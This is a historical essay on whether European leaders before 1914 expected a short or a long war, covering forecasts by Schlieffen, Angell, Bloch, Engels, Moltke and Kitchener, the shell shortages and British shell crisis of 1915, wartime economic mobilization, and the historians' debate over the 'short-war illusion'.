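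Jan Bloch had used this reasoning in his 1898 forecast. Blanning and Strachan (2000), in *Military Modernization 1789-1918*, point out its odd implication that the more advanced a country's economy, the less able it would be to fight. In 1914 some Russians expected their country, with its peasant farms and small foreign trade, to outlast richer enemies.

### Schlieffen's article and the bankers

Schlieffen made the economic case for a short war in "War Today", which he published in *Deutsche Revue* in 1909, three years after he retired. He wrote that long wars had become impossible because a nation's existence depended on uninterrupted trade and industry. War stopped both, he argued, so it had to be decided quickly to get them going again, and no state could wage a war of exhaustion when maintaining millions of soldiers cost billions.

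In another passage, quoted on the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Schlieffen claimed that arms factories had done more than all the peace congresses to make states friendly to one another. The site presents this as a reason wars would be shorter, but it reads more like a reason governments would avoid them. Newspapers abroad were more interested in his picture of Germany and Austria-Hungary surrounded by enemies. The Manawatu Herald's *War at the Present Day* (1909), apparently a New Zealand summary of the essay, dwells on this encirclement.

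The economic argument soon entered official doctrine. The German service regulations of 1 January 1910 gave reasons why a war would end quickly, including the call-up of all fit men, the cost, the difficulty of feeding the army, and the disruption of trade, transport, industry and agriculture. Some German officers disagreed. Colmar von der Goltz, the most widely read of them, expected many battles and perhaps a long war, in which a well-run army could wear its enemy down.

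Schlieffen reasoned that every industrial economy would fail in a long war, and that Germany would lose such a war because its enemies had greater resources. According to The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014), he and his followers thought Germany lacked the economic strength for a long war, especially if Britain joined France and Russia.

Schlieffen's plan to attack early made economic sense only if Germany would run out of food, money or materials before its enemies did. If every economy were going to fail within months, Germany could have defended its frontiers and waited for France and Russia to give up. The younger Moltke, who wanted to keep the Netherlands neutral as a "wind pipe" for imports, seems to have thought that Germany could hold out for some time.

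Morgan-Owen reports that some people in France and Russia also expected a short war, because they thought Britain could end it within four months by cutting Germany off from overseas trade.

Economists and finance officials were often just as confident that the war would be short. The writer David Garnett recalled that John Maynard Keynes, then a young Cambridge economist, told friends in August 1914 that the war could hardly last much more than a year. Keynes thought that the belligerents were rich but could turn only a small part of their wealth into weapons, and would have to make peace when they had used up that part. Hungary's finance minister, János Teleszky, reportedly told his colleagues that he could pay for three weeks of war.

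### What Norman Angell argued

In *The Great Illusion*, the British journalist Norman Angell described his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". Readers often add him to this list, and many have wrongly said that he proved war impossible a few years before it broke out. He first published the book in 1909 under another title and enlarged it in later editions.

He argued that conquest was no longer profitable. A modern country's wealth consisted largely of credit, contracts and trade, which a conqueror could not carry home and would probably destroy by trying. In his best-known illustration, German soldiers loot the Bank of England, and the resulting panic ruins German banks too, because they depend on London. Taking a province would not make the average German richer either, since its inhabitants would still own their farms and factories.

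Angell thought war was possible. He feared that governments would fight because they wrongly believed that victory would enrich them, and he hoped to change their minds. Some of his admirers went further. Lord Esher, an influential adviser on British defense, lectured that the commercial and financial ruin a modern war would bring made it almost unthinkable.

The outbreak of war in 1914 therefore refuted Esher but not Angell. The winners' financial losses support Angell's main claim, though he probably underestimated how much a conqueror could take by force. The German army held Belgium and much of industrial northern France for four years and took coal, metals, machinery and labor from them. These helped Germany keep fighting but did not come close to covering the cost of the war.

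### Shells for six months

According to *Shells Crisis of 1915* (Strachan, 2016), most armies revised their estimates of how many shells their quick-firing guns would need after the wars that began in 1899, and doubled their stocks. By 1914 they held between 1,000 and 1,500 rounds per gun, which they thought would last about six months.

StrategyPage's *British Munitions Production During the Great War, 1914-1918* instead traces the estimates to the war of 1870, when Prussian guns each fired about two rounds a day, or roughly 360 in six months. Strachan's account fits the numbers better, because a stock of 1,000 rounds per gun allowed for almost six a day over six months. But the planners may have taken the six months from 1870, though not the rate of fire.

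Armies also had practical reasons not to store more shells. Strachan explains that a larger reserve might have become obsolete before anyone used it, and that armies relied on industry to begin making shells while they fired their stocks. Cost was another reason, and Stevenson's *Field Artillery Revolution* describes how re-equipping with quick-firing guns strained the finances and factories of the other powers. But planning for new production was weak. State arsenals made most of the shells, and few governments had prepared private firms to help.

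The table gives each army's shell stocks and rate of use. The French and German rates, from StrategyPage's *Short Rounds*, are averages for the first 120 days of the war. Military Review's *Appetite for War* gives the Russian stock and says it ran out at the beginning of 1915, which implies that the army used at least six or seven rounds per gun a day. Estimates of output in 1914 vary, so the output figures are only a guide.

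| Army | Shells per field gun, August 1914 | Daily use | Daily output |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | About 1,300 | 30,000, or 10.7 per gun | About 13,600 planned |
| Germany | About 1,000 | Nearly 37,000, or 7.4 per gun | Too low to stop the stock from falling |
| Britain | About 1,500 | One per gun allowed to some batteries in February 1915 | About five per gun reached France in January 1915 |
| Russia | 1,000 | At least six or seven per gun | A few thousand at most |

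A simple formula gives the time a stock will last:

days of fire = stock ÷ (daily use − daily output)

StrategyPage's French figures imply about 2,800 guns in use, so an output of 13,600 shells a day would have given each gun 4.9. A gun firing 10.7 shells a day would then have drawn 5.8 a day from its stock of 1,300, which would have lasted about 224 days. The planners' six months looks cautious by that measure. But if the guns had fired twice as fast, each would have drawn 16.5 shells a day, and the stock would have lasted only 79 days.

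The French experience was closer to the lower figure. On 24 September, the fifty-fourth day of mobilization, Joffre estimated that he had shells for 15 more days. Using up a stock of 1,300 in 69 days means firing about 19 a day, more than three times the rate in the first calculation. The 120-day average is misleading because it includes the late autumn, when armies were rationing shells. According to StrategyPage, guns in battle often fired 200 rounds each in a day.

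Serbia's use of shells in 1913 had been a warning. Šarenac (2024), in *The Serbian Army and Its Struggle with the Ammunition Crisis of 1914*, reports that the Serbian army used some 50,000 shrapnel shells in the First Balkan War but more than 140,000 in the shorter Second Balkan War, against the better-equipped Bulgarians. If the army's 248 modern field guns fired nearly all of those 140,000 shells in about a month of fighting, each used some 17 a day. At that rate, the great powers' stocks would have lasted two or three months.

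### The shortages of autumn 1914

France ran short of shells within six weeks of the outbreak of war, during the battle of the Marne. By late September, according to Šarenac, the British in France had shells for only a few days, and Russian officers were writing of an "ammunition famine". Several large Austro-Hungarian units were barely able to fight. Germany's stock lasted longer, but on 14 November it had only four days' supply left.

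Strachan argues that the armies had recognized the danger of shell shortages but expected transport to limit their fire before production did. In a war of movement, a battery could use only the shells it carried or could fetch from nearby. Once the front stopped moving, trains could supply the guns regularly and gunners had more targets, so factory output became the limit. Armies also needed high-explosive shells instead of shrapnel to attack trenches, and heavy guns, which took longer to make.

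The Serbian army began the war with little more than 500 shrapnel shells for each field gun, about a third of what its own regulations required. It got through the autumn with help from France and Russia, a loan of shells from neutral Greece, and its own arsenal at Kragujevac. One French shipment arrived in November with cartridges a few millimeters too long for the Serbian version of the 75-millimeter gun. The French had not managed to run two production lines in the confusion, and sent the shells they had. Šarenac finds no sign of the deception that Serbian novelists and filmmakers later suspected.

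To speed up production, French factories made the new shells in two parts, and German factories used cast iron instead of steel. As a result, some shells burst inside the barrel, killing the crew, and others failed to explode.

The shortage lasted through the winter in several armies. In December the French ambassador in Russia, Maurice Paléologue, was distressed to learn that the Russians lacked rifles as well as shells, according to WWI Today. The medical officer J.C. Dunn noted on 27 February 1915 that the British batteries near him could fire only one round per gun a day except in emergencies. Germany resolved its shortage sooner, by the spring of 1915, although Strachan dates the full conversion of industry to 1916.

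### The British crisis of May 1915

Britain had planned to send only a small army abroad and had the most to build. The Western Front Association's *The Munitionette’s First Heavy Shell* blames the Treasury for funding only the minimum at the lowest price, and the War Office for buying light field guns instead of heavy ones. Britain therefore had few heavy guns, no shells in stock for them, and little industry that could quickly make more.

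On 10 March 1915 the British attacked at Neuve Chapelle, in northern France, and took the village but could not break through. On 9 May they failed again at nearby Aubers Ridge, where the bombardment did little damage and many shells were defective. The British commander, Sir John French, blamed a lack of ammunition and told Charles Repington, the military correspondent of *The Times*, so. On 14 May the paper reported that the shortage of shells was causing defeat.

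Popular accounts disagree about which battle set off the scandal. *This Day In History* names Aubers Ridge, while *The Shell Scandal, 1915* names Neuve Chapelle. The date of the article points to Aubers Ridge as the immediate cause, but French had been complaining since March.

The British army was short of shells, but this does not fully explain its defeats. *The Shell Scandal, 1915* cites the historian Martin Gilbert's calculation that the British fired more shells in 35 minutes at Neuve Chapelle than in the entire Boer War. The National Archives (2015) calls the shortage a scapegoat for a larger tactical failure. The gunners had opened a way into the German trenches, but commanders were slow to send reserves through it. Strachan agrees that generals used the shortage to excuse their mistakes, but thinks they were right that they needed more guns and shells.

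The scandal and the resignation of Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, over the Dardanelles campaign helped bring down the Liberal government, which the prime minister, H.H. Asquith, replaced with a coalition later in May. The coalition set up a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George. Another article, the Western Front Association's *How Far Was the Shells Crisis of 1915 Exploited*, argues that Lloyd George used the crisis to reshape politics for his own advantage. He did gain from it, and became prime minister in December 1916, but he had already been working on munitions since October 1914, when a cabinet committee took up the problem. French lost his command at the end of 1915.

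The ministry soon controlled nearly 100 main categories of goods, from iron and steel to gas masks and waste paper, according to *Ministry of Munitions* on Grace's Guide. It also had powers over workers a year before Britain introduced conscription for the army.

Other governments made similar changes. The French put the socialist politician Albert Thomas in charge of munitions within the War Ministry. Russian businessmen formed a war industries committee, but the tsar's government was reluctant to work with it. In Germany the army demanded a huge increase in weapons in September 1916, under what became known as the Hindenburg Programme, but the state never created a single ministry with full control of munitions.

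### Why the factories kept working

The first predictions of the economic argument for a short war came true. The London and New York stock exchanges closed on 31 July 1914. London finance houses had guaranteed hundreds of millions of pounds of merchants' debts and could no longer collect from the foreign debtors. Unemployment among German trade union members rose from about 3 percent in July to more than 22 percent in August.

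The forecasters underestimated how much governments could do next. The British government let debtors delay payment, covered the Bank of England's losses on the merchants' debts, and issued paper money. The German central bank stopped exchanging its notes for gold. Governments then paid for the war by selling bonds to their citizens and printing money, much more than by raising taxes. This caused inflation but did not stop the war, because a government without gold could still buy coal and labor at home as long as its people accepted its paper money.

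Government orders also replaced lost customers. Strachan describes how states offered private firms contracts with guaranteed profits, which made converting their plants worthwhile. German unemployment was back to about its prewar level by the spring of 1915, and employers soon had too few workers. The army needed the same men, and governments learned to divide them between military service and the factories, which forecasters had expected conscription to close. France had brought home about half a million skilled workers from the army by the end of 1915. Employers also hired women, who made up a large part of the workforce in British and French munitions plants by the end of the war.

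A shortage of raw materials was a greater danger to Germany, which the British navy cut off from most overseas supplies. In August 1914 Walther Rathenau, head of the electrical company AEG, warned the Prussian War Ministry that stocks of essential materials would last only a few months. The ministry put him in charge of a new raw materials department. His staff recorded the country's supplies, took control of scarce metals, chemicals and textiles, and set up companies to buy these materials and distribute them to manufacturers. They also used stocks the army had captured in Belgium and France.

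The most urgent problem was the supply of nitrates, the nitrogen compounds needed for explosives, which Germany had imported mostly from Chile. In 1913 the chemical company BASF had opened a plant that used Fritz Haber's method of making ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in the air, under high pressure and with a catalyst. Before the war it sold the ammonia mainly for fertilizer. During the war BASF's chemists built equipment to turn ammonia into nitric acid on a large scale, and by the middle of 1915 Germany could make explosives without Chilean nitrates.

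Britain and France bought the shells, steel and machine tools they lacked from American factories and borrowed money from American banks. Russia also placed large orders abroad, but its distance from suppliers and its few open ports delayed delivery.

### What failed in 1914 and what held by 1918

The forecasters were most clearly wrong about how soon economic strain would end the war, since no great power made peace for economic reasons in the first two years. They were also wrong to think that advanced economies would fail first, because industrial countries could more easily borrow and change what they produced. A simple economy was not the advantage some Russians had expected, but Blanning and Strachan note that poorer countries could also fight for years, as Russia, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire did, partly because armies still needed men above all.

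Over a longer period, the fourth step of the argument looks better. By 1916 Russia was making far more shells than in 1914, but its railways could not carry enough food and fuel to the cities as well as supplies to the front. Inflation made peasants less willing to sell grain. In March 1917 women workers and people queuing for bread in Petrograd, the capital, began the protests that ended the monarchy. Hunger was not the only cause, since the army had also suffered terrible losses, but the revolution came out of the kind of breakdown the forecasters had described.

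Germany's substitutes did not provide enough nitrogen for both shells and fertilizer, and farmers had also lost men and horses to the army. With the blockade cutting off imported food and fodder, harvests and rations fell. In the winter of 1916-17 many city dwellers lived largely on turnips. Estimates of civilian deaths from wartime shortages range from about 400,000 to more than 750,000.

German leaders then applied the same economic reasoning to Britain. In December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff argued that submarines could starve Britain into making peace within months, before American troops could affect the war. The Kaiser approved the campaign in January 1917, and the United States entered the war in April. The submarines sank a great many ships that spring, but the British organized convoys, grew more food and later rationed it.

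The American troops and supplies strengthened an enemy that Germany was already struggling to match. In 1918 the German army attacked in the west and gained ground, but it lacked the men, horses, trucks and food to keep going. The Allies drove it back from July onward, and by the end of September its commanders were asking for an armistice. The army still had shells, and German factories were still working. Military defeat was the immediate cause of the collapse, but shortages had weakened both the army and the people who supplied it. Schlieffen was wrong to claim that industrial states could not fight a long war, but the fear that Germany would lose one proved justified.

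## Forecasts of a long war: the elder Moltke, Engels, Bloch and Kitchener

Others shared Schlieffen's fear of a long war. Between 1887 and August 1914, the revolutionary Friedrich Engels, Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, the banker Ivan Bloch and the British war minister Lord Kitchener each forecast one, and each wanted a different response from his audience.

### Engels and the elder Moltke

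Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, had studied armies for much of his life. In December 1887, in *Introduction to Borkheim*, a preface to a pamphlet against German nationalists, he forecast that Germany's next war would be a world war. In three or four years, eight to ten million soldiers would do as much damage as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, but across the whole continent. Famine, disease and bankruptcy would follow, and dozens of monarchs would lose their crowns. Engels thought it impossible to foresee who would win. He was certain only that general exhaustion would prepare the way for the working class to take power.

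Engels seems to have based this forecast mainly on the size of the armies. A few weeks later, in *Engels to Friedrich Adolph Sorge*, a letter to a friend in America, he raised his estimate to between ten and fifteen million men and wondered how anyone would feed them. He did not want this war, even though he expected it to end in the triumph of socialism. He told Sorge that nationalism would swamp the workers' movement and set it back for years.

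The elder Moltke gave his forecast to the Reichstag, the German parliament, on 14 May 1890. He was 89 and had retired as chief of staff two years earlier. According to The Spectator's *Two Speeches in the Reichstag*, he said that governments had grown cautious and that the danger now came from discontented peoples and ambitious nationalities. He argued that the great powers were too heavily armed for one or two campaigns to make any of them accept hard terms, or to stop it from fighting again a year or so later. He said the next war might last seven years, or even thirty.

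Moltke had seen France raise new armies after Sedan, so he had good reason to doubt that one great victory would end a war. He did not base his argument on firepower. The Spectator's own explanation was that the armies were equal and that new rings of fortresses would delay any victory.

He was speaking for a bill to enlarge the peacetime army by about 18,000 men. He told the deputies that armaments were expensive but an invasion would cost far more, and reminded them that Napoleon had extorted £40 million from a poor Prussia. A frightening forecast helped his case, and a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past credited the speech with getting the bill through. When the government asked for more soldiers again in 1893, Engels's *Can Europe Disarm?* gave the Social Democrats in parliament a case for disarmament instead.

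### Bloch's argument

Jan Bloch's forecast was by far the most detailed. His six volumes appeared in Russian in 1898, and the English journalist W.T. Stead published a translation of the last one in 1899, with a long interview at the front. In *Is War Now Impossible?*, Bloch admitted he had no military authority of his own. He had spent eight years on the subject and relied heavily on figures from soldiers.

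Bloch began with the rifle. Older bullets flew in a high arc that carried them over men's heads for most of their flight, but modern ones flew flat enough to hit a man anywhere along some 660 yards, and he expected new rifles to nearly double that distance. Smokeless powder hid the rifleman, who now carried 170 cartridges, compared with 84 in 1877.

Artillery made the ground even deadlier. Bloch used statistics from a Prussian general, Rohne, to estimate the effect of artillery on 10,000 men attacking a fortified position in loose formation. While they covered 2,200 yards, the defenders' guns would fire 1,450 rounds and scatter 275,000 bullets and fragments, of which 10,330 would strike the attackers. Bloch concluded that the guns might hit every man. His figures do not quite support that, because some men would be hit several times and others not at all. If each hit was equally likely to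 fall on any man, about 3,600 would escape. Still, few attacks could survive losing nearly two-thirds of the men before they reached the trenches.

A belt of ground about a thousand paces wide, which nobody could cross alive, would separate the two armies, so soldiers would have to dig. "Everybody will be entrenched in the next war," Bloch told Stead, and he thought the spade would matter as much as the rifle. A hundred men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action over the last 300 yards, so attackers would need to outnumber defenders by eight to one. Marching round the flank would seldom work either, since a small force could hold out until help arrived. Battles would last for days, and both sides would probably claim to have won.

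Invaders would also meet lines of fortresses, each of which would take at least 120 days to capture. Bloch expected generals to attack anyway at first, lose men on a terrible scale, and then give up, leaving the two armies in a stalemate.

Bloch thought the size of the armies would make matters worse. *Is War Now Impossible?* gives 5.1 million men for Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy and 5.4 million for France and Russia. He expected many of them to be reservists who had forgotten their training, and he expected sharpshooters to kill most of their officers within weeks. He thought an army without officers would turn into a mob.

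Bloch considered the economic obstacles the most serious. At eight shillings a day for each soldier, ten million men would cost £4 million a day, and he calculated that a single year would cost more than all Europe's wars between Waterloo and 1878. Without foreign wheat, Germany would lack bread for 102 days of the year even if conditions were otherwise those of peacetime. Mobilization would also take at least half of its strongest farm workers, and the army would be using the railways. Governments would print money, prices would climb, and hunger would reach the industrial cities first, where the socialists were strongest. Bloch expected famine to decide the war and thought revolution would probably follow.

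Bloch thought nobody could win quickly and governments should find another way to settle their disputes. Schlieffen later gave the opposite advice, based on much the same economics.

Stead chose the English title, which helped give Bloch a reputation for having said that war could not happen. Bloch was partly to blame, because he told Stead, "There will be no war in the future," though when pressed he agreed that governments could still start one. "Impossible" was a careless word for his view, which was that no great power could win a war without losses that outweighed the gains.

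Bloch's purpose was political. European states were spending £250 million a year preparing for war, and he wanted the money to go to education and to Russia's peasants, whose poverty he described with anger. He also tried to frighten rulers by warning that the cost of armaments would bring on a socialist revolution. Tsar Nicholas II had called a peace conference at The Hague for 1899, and Bloch hoped that a committee of experts there would examine his evidence.

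### Where Bloch was wrong

Bloch made many mistakes, some of them basic, but he foresaw the western front of 1915 better than any general staff did. *Science and the Great War*, a British wartime work, found that his account of trench fighting had largely proved correct and asked whether famine and national bankruptcy would follow too.

Bloch wrongly expected generals to stop attacking after the first slaughter, but they went on for four years. An American wartime article, Utah Digital Newspapers' *War Prophecy Comes True*, credited him with foreseeing the famine and bankruptcy but noted that the killing had not lessened. He also exaggerated the difficulty of attacking. The Germans took the forts of Liège in less than two weeks, not four months, and armies with heavy artillery often captured front-line trenches without anything like an eight-to-one advantage in men.

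Bloch's estimates of the effect of rifle fire contradicted his own forecast of trench warfare. He noted that soldiers in earlier wars had fired between 8½ and 164 shots for each man they disabled, so anyone with 170 cartridges should be able to hit at least one enemy. He concluded that two equal armies could annihilate each other. But soldiers in trenches make poor targets, and in 1914–18 armies fired thousands of bullets for every man they hit.

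Bloch was also wrong about ammunition. When Stead suggested that armies firing so fast would run out, Bloch answered that there was always plenty of powder and shot, but armies ran short of shells in 1914.

Bloch's worst mistake was to doubt that states could sustain such a war. He questioned whether even the richest could bear a year of it. He thought loans and paper money would only delay the difficulty, but they delayed it for years. He expected Russia to endure best because it produced more grain than it consumed, yet Russia was the first great power to collapse. He also expected the victors' societies to break up, but Britain and France kept their systems of government.

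Bloch was right that hunger and revolution would help to end the war in Russia, Austria-Hungary and Germany, but he gave no date, so his forecast could fit a war of almost any length. He cited Moltke's opinion that nobody could expect a decision in under two years, then said that economic and social trouble would probably stop the fighting before either side got what it wanted.

### Kitchener's three years

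Field Marshal Lord Kitchener made his forecast after the war had begun. He became Britain's war secretary on 5 August 1914 and told the cabinet that only great battles on the Continent could end the war, and that Britain must be ready to field armies of millions for several years. Weapons and Warfare quotes the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, who recalled that most ministers had found a war of three years "unlikely, if not incredible". Grey later attributed the forecast to a flash of instinct, because Kitchener had not foreseen the trenches.

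Grey was probably unfair to Kitchener. Hansard (1914) records that on 25 August Kitchener told the House of Lords that the enemy empires had already called up almost all their men, so their armies would shrink while Britain's grew. This is a sound argument from manpower, and it doesn't depend on trench warfare. 1914-1918-online's *Soldier and Statesman* adds that he did not expect Britain to reach full strength until 1917, when the other powers would be close to exhaustion and a fresh British army would count for most. He may also have been thinking of South Africa, where he had ended the Boer War by slowly wearing his enemy down.

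In the same speech, Kitchener said that nobody could predict how long the war would last. Recruits signed on for the duration or for three years, whichever was shorter, and he explained that after three years others would be ready to replace them.

Kitchener asked for his first 100,000 volunteers on 7 August and began to raise the New Armies, each a copy of the six infantry divisions that Britain had ready for service abroad. By the end of 1915 nearly 2.5 million men had volunteered, and Britain eventually fielded more than seventy divisions. 1914-1918-online calls the process haphazard, partly because recruiters took skilled workers whom the munitions factories needed.

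### The four forecasts and the war

Kitchener had the easiest task, since he already knew who was fighting. All four men also look better in hindsight because historians have forgotten many forecasts that were far off.

| | What happened | Engels, 1887 | Moltke, 1890 | Bloch, 1898 | Kitchener, 1914 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four years and three months | Three or four years: right | Perhaps seven years or thirty: right that it would be long | Two years or more, unless society gave way first: half right | At least three years: right |
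| Stalemate | In the west from late 1914 until 1918, much less in the east | No quick decision: right, but no trenches | No quick defeat of a great power: right, but no trenches | Trenches and deadlock: right for the west | Great battles would decide: missed the trenches |
| Losses | Nine or ten million soldiers dead | Devastation: right, but the armies were several times larger | No estimate | Slaughter, then few attacks: half right | Heavy, no estimate |
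| Economic endurance | No great power collapsed before 1917 | Bankruptcy and famine: half right | States could recover and fight on: right | Doubted that states could sustain it, Russia safest: mostly wrong | Others near exhaustion by 1917: right |
| Outcome | Allied victory, with four empires gone by 1922 | Fallen crowns: right. Workers in power: only in Russia, and in their name | No winner named | No victor, ruin on both sides: wrong about the winners | British strength would tell at the end: right |

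Engels's prediction about crowns came true in 1918, when some twenty German kings, dukes and princes lost their thrones along with the Kaiser. According to the National Interest's *How Friedrich Engels’ Predictions for World War I Came True*, the parts of his forecast that failed were the most ideological ones. Kitchener has the best record in the table, but Bloch made many more specific claims and so had more chances to be wrong. Bloch was also the only one of the four to explain why the armies would get stuck.

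### Why the warnings changed little

Most of the evidence used here for soldiers' replies to Bloch comes from Bloch himself, who had an interest in showing that they agreed with him. By his account, officers accepted his facts but rejected his conclusion. The Tsar had the War Ministry set up a council of experts to examine the book. The council found some mistakes but recommended the book for every staff officer. The main disagreement was over the bayonet, which General Dragomirov, a Russian veteran, still thought would decide battles.

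Other military writers argued that rapid fire would make soldiers lose their calm and waste their shots. Bloch replied with figures from Chile's civil war of 1891, where each company with modern rifles had put 82 men out of action and each company with old ones only 34. After 1905 officers had a stronger argument against Bloch, because at Mukden the Japanese had attacked and beaten a Russian army at least as large as their own. Bloch's rule of eight to one implied that this was impossible.

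Officers could also accept Bloch's prediction of trench warfare without accepting that war was useless, since they could hope to overcome trenches with more guns or a flanking march. Bloch was asking soldiers to conclude that their profession had no future, and he joked to Stead that this was too much to expect.

A long war was also hard to plan for. A general staff could draw up a timetable for the first forty days because it knew its own trains and regiments. Preparing for a third year would have meant deciding who would bring in the harvest, what the factories would make and how to feed the cities. General staffs had no authority over these matters, and they did not always welcome civilians who looked into them. Bloch described how a French minister, Auguste Burdeau, appointed a committee of economists to find out how France would get its bread in wartime. The military authorities objected,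 and the government suspended the inquiry.

Moltke and Kitchener got results because they asked people who could provide more soldiers, which armies wanted anyway. Moltke's speech gave Germany a larger army but did nothing to prepare the country for the seven-year war he had mentioned. Engels and Bloch, who had no power over governments, wanted them to give up armaments. The Hague conference of 1899 created a court of arbitration that states could choose to use, but it put no limit on armaments.

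Only Kitchener turned his forecast into preparations for a long war, which he could do as Secretary of State for War. Other ministers soon joined him in publicly predicting a long war. Century Ireland's *Winston Churchill* (1914) reported on 12 September 1914 that Churchill, who ran the navy, had told a recruiting meeting to expect a "long and sombre" war that would need a million British soldiers on the Continent. Volunteers enlisted much faster than the War Office could supply them with rifles and shells.

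## Did the leaders of 1914 expect a short war?

Churchill's warning to recruits does not fit the usual picture of 1914, in which leaders on every side promised a quick victory. In the best-known example, the Kaiser told departing soldiers they would be home before the leaves fell. Many people did say such things that summer, but historians disagree about whether the ministers and generals who chose war believed them.

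### Farrar's account

The American historian Bernadotte Schmitt wrote in 1958 that most people had expected a brief struggle and had not taken Kitchener's prediction of a three-year war very seriously. Lancelot Farrar's *The Short-War Illusion* (1973) traces how this expectation fared in German strategy, diplomacy and domestic politics from August to December 1914. The part on August to October is titled "The Assumption Tested", and the part on November and December "The Illusion Shattered".

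Some German decisions of that autumn fit his account. On 9 September, the day the armies began to retreat from the Marne, the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, approved a list of terms to impose on France and Belgium. Ten weeks later Falkenhayn, who had replaced the younger Moltke as head of the General Staff, told Bethmann Hollweg that Germany could not beat Russia, France and Britain together and should seek a separate peace with Russia. Bethmann Hollweg had little reason to prepare peace terms in the sixth week if he expected years of fighting, unless he wanted to be ready in case France collapsed.

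Michael Howard gave a subtler version of the older view in *The Great War: Mystery or Error?*, published in The National Interest. He wrote that professional soldiers had studied the American Civil War and the war in Manchuria and knew how much the new weapons could help a defender. They thought the next war would have to be short because hardly anyone except the British believed a long one could be won. "Have to be" could mean that a war was bound to end soon, or that Germany had to end it soon or lose. Since the 1990s, historians have mostly argued about which of these meanings German leaders had in mind.

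### The revision

Stig Förster started the revision with *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995), which treated the General Staff's short-war illusion as a myth. He returned to the subject in a 1996 essay, which Allan Mitchell discussed in a review of *Lange und kurze Wege in den Ersten Weltkrieg* (1998). Gerhard Ritter had already shown that the Schlieffen Plan was full of risks. Förster agreed, but argued that the officers knew this. In his view, Moltke and his colleagues expected a long war that Germany would very probably not win.

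Holger Herwig came to similar conclusions in 2002 and saw in them "a much darker side to Berlin's decision for war". The political scientist Keir Lieber went further than either in *The New History of World War I and What It Means* (2007), arguing that German leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate Europe and knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody.

Morgan-Owen extended the argument from Germany to all the great powers. Foch, despite his faith in battle, wrote that wars since Napoleon absorbed all the resources of a nation. Russian planners wanted a quick decision but tended to think that both Russia and Germany could keep up a long war. Jean-Jacques Becker, who studied French opinion in 1914, still writes that every army's plans envisaged a rapid war decided by one or two battles. He and Morgan-Owen may both be right, since Becker is describing plans and Morgan-Owen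 is describing beliefs.

### What the younger Moltke said, and to whom

The dispute is largely about Moltke, who ran the General Staff for eight years before the war and said different things to different people. The table lists eight of his statements. Mombauer quotes or summarizes those of 1909, 1911, 1912 and August 1914. The first comes from a letter to his wife, and Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, recorded the May 1914 statement in his memoirs.

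| Date | Audience | What Moltke said |
|---|---|---|
| January 1905 | The Kaiser | A war with France would be a long, wearisome struggle that would exhaust Germany even if it won |
| 1909 | Conrad | Germany needed a speedy decision, which was hardly possible against Russia |
| 1911 | A staff paper on the Netherlands | Germany needed neutral Dutch ports in case the war went on |
| December 1911 | An outline of his war plan | Germany could hope for an early decision against France, but Russia could drag the war out |
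| December 1912 | The chancellor | Germany could hope for a speedy decision against France, but an offensive into Russia would have no foreseeable end |
| May 1914 | Conrad | He hoped to be finished with France six weeks after operations began |
| Late July 1914 | The chancellor | A general war would ruin the civilization of almost all Europe for decades |
| 5 August 1914 | The Bavarian envoy | An immediate attack through Belgium was the only way to victory |

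These statements contradict each other less than they seem to. From 1909 onward, whenever Moltke spoke of a quick decision, he meant one against France. In December 1911 he wrote that Germany had to end the war quickly "at least on one side". He gave no date for when the war with Russia would end. Much of the evidence for a short-war illusion in Berlin, including the famous forty days, concerns only the campaign in the west.

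Moltke contradicted himself about how long France would fight. In 1905 he said that the French would not give in until Germany had broken the strength of the whole nation, but by 1911 he thought they could hardly fight on after losing the first great battles. He may have changed his mind, or he may have needed to believe that France would give in early once he was responsible for a plan that depended on it.

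Moltke's motives also varied with his audience. He wanted Conrad to attack Russia while most of the German army was in France, so he had reason to sound confident. In 1912 he was pressing the government for more troops. His warning of late July 1914 came in a memorandum that blamed Russia for the coming disaster, and putting his fears on record would protect him if the war went badly. The 1905 warning is harder to explain by self-interest, because he was talking to the emperor who was about to make him chief of staff and had little to gain by telling him that victory would ruin the country.

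Even so, Moltke did not always act as if he expected a long war. He sent two corps to East Prussia in late August 1914, after three weeks of good news had made him hope for a short one.

### The Dutch "wind pipe"

What leaders did is usually better evidence than what they said, and the revisionists' best example is Moltke's decision not to invade the Netherlands. In 1911 he wrote that the country would be a "windpipe so that we can breathe". He accepted a risky attack on Liège to keep imports coming through Dutch ports, which Germany would hardly have needed in a forty-day campaign.

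But Moltke also had reasons that applied to a short war. He argued in 1911 that if Britain came in to defend Belgian neutrality, it would have to respect Dutch neutrality too and could not land troops on the Dutch coast. In November 1914 he said he had not wanted to drive the Netherlands into the enemy camp, and in 1915 he added that a hostile Dutch army would have weakened his right wing. The decision not to invade the Netherlands therefore shows that Moltke thought a long war possible and prepared for it, but not how likely he thought one was.

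The younger Moltke's other preparations are also hard to interpret. At the end of 1912 he began to demand a much larger army. Stein attributes this mainly to Russian rearmament, and partly to Moltke's expectation of a long war in which each side would have to mobilize its whole nation. But an army chief who wants more soldiers has a reason to predict a long war, as the elder Moltke had done in the Reichstag.

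The Prussian War Ministry, by contrast, expected a short war. Its officials assumed that modern economies were so sensitive that whichever side lost the opening battles would give up. They refused Moltke's requests for stockpiles because of this belief, though refusing also saved money. Germany's shell stocks, which were enough for about six months, therefore reflect the ministry's views more than the General Staff's. The army's theorists were also divided. General Wilhelm von Blume, like Goltz, expected a long war, while Schlieffen's pupils on the staff mostly expected a short one.

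Germany's leaders disagreed in 1914 about how long the war would last, and the officials who could have prepared for a long war were among the least inclined to expect one. Neither Farrar nor Lieber describes this division well.

### Britain's measures of August 1914

Britain's government did prepare for a long war, at least after it had joined one. Morgan-Owen points to a series of economic and naval measures:

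- The state insured merchant ships against war risks so that trade could continue.
- It bought sugar and other food to prevent shortages.
- The Admiralty requisitioned millions of tons of merchant shipping and began to use it to supply Britain's allies as well.
- On 15 August Churchill proposed to continue work on large warships already under construction and to order new destroyers and submarines. He wanted the government to review the whole position after the first six months.

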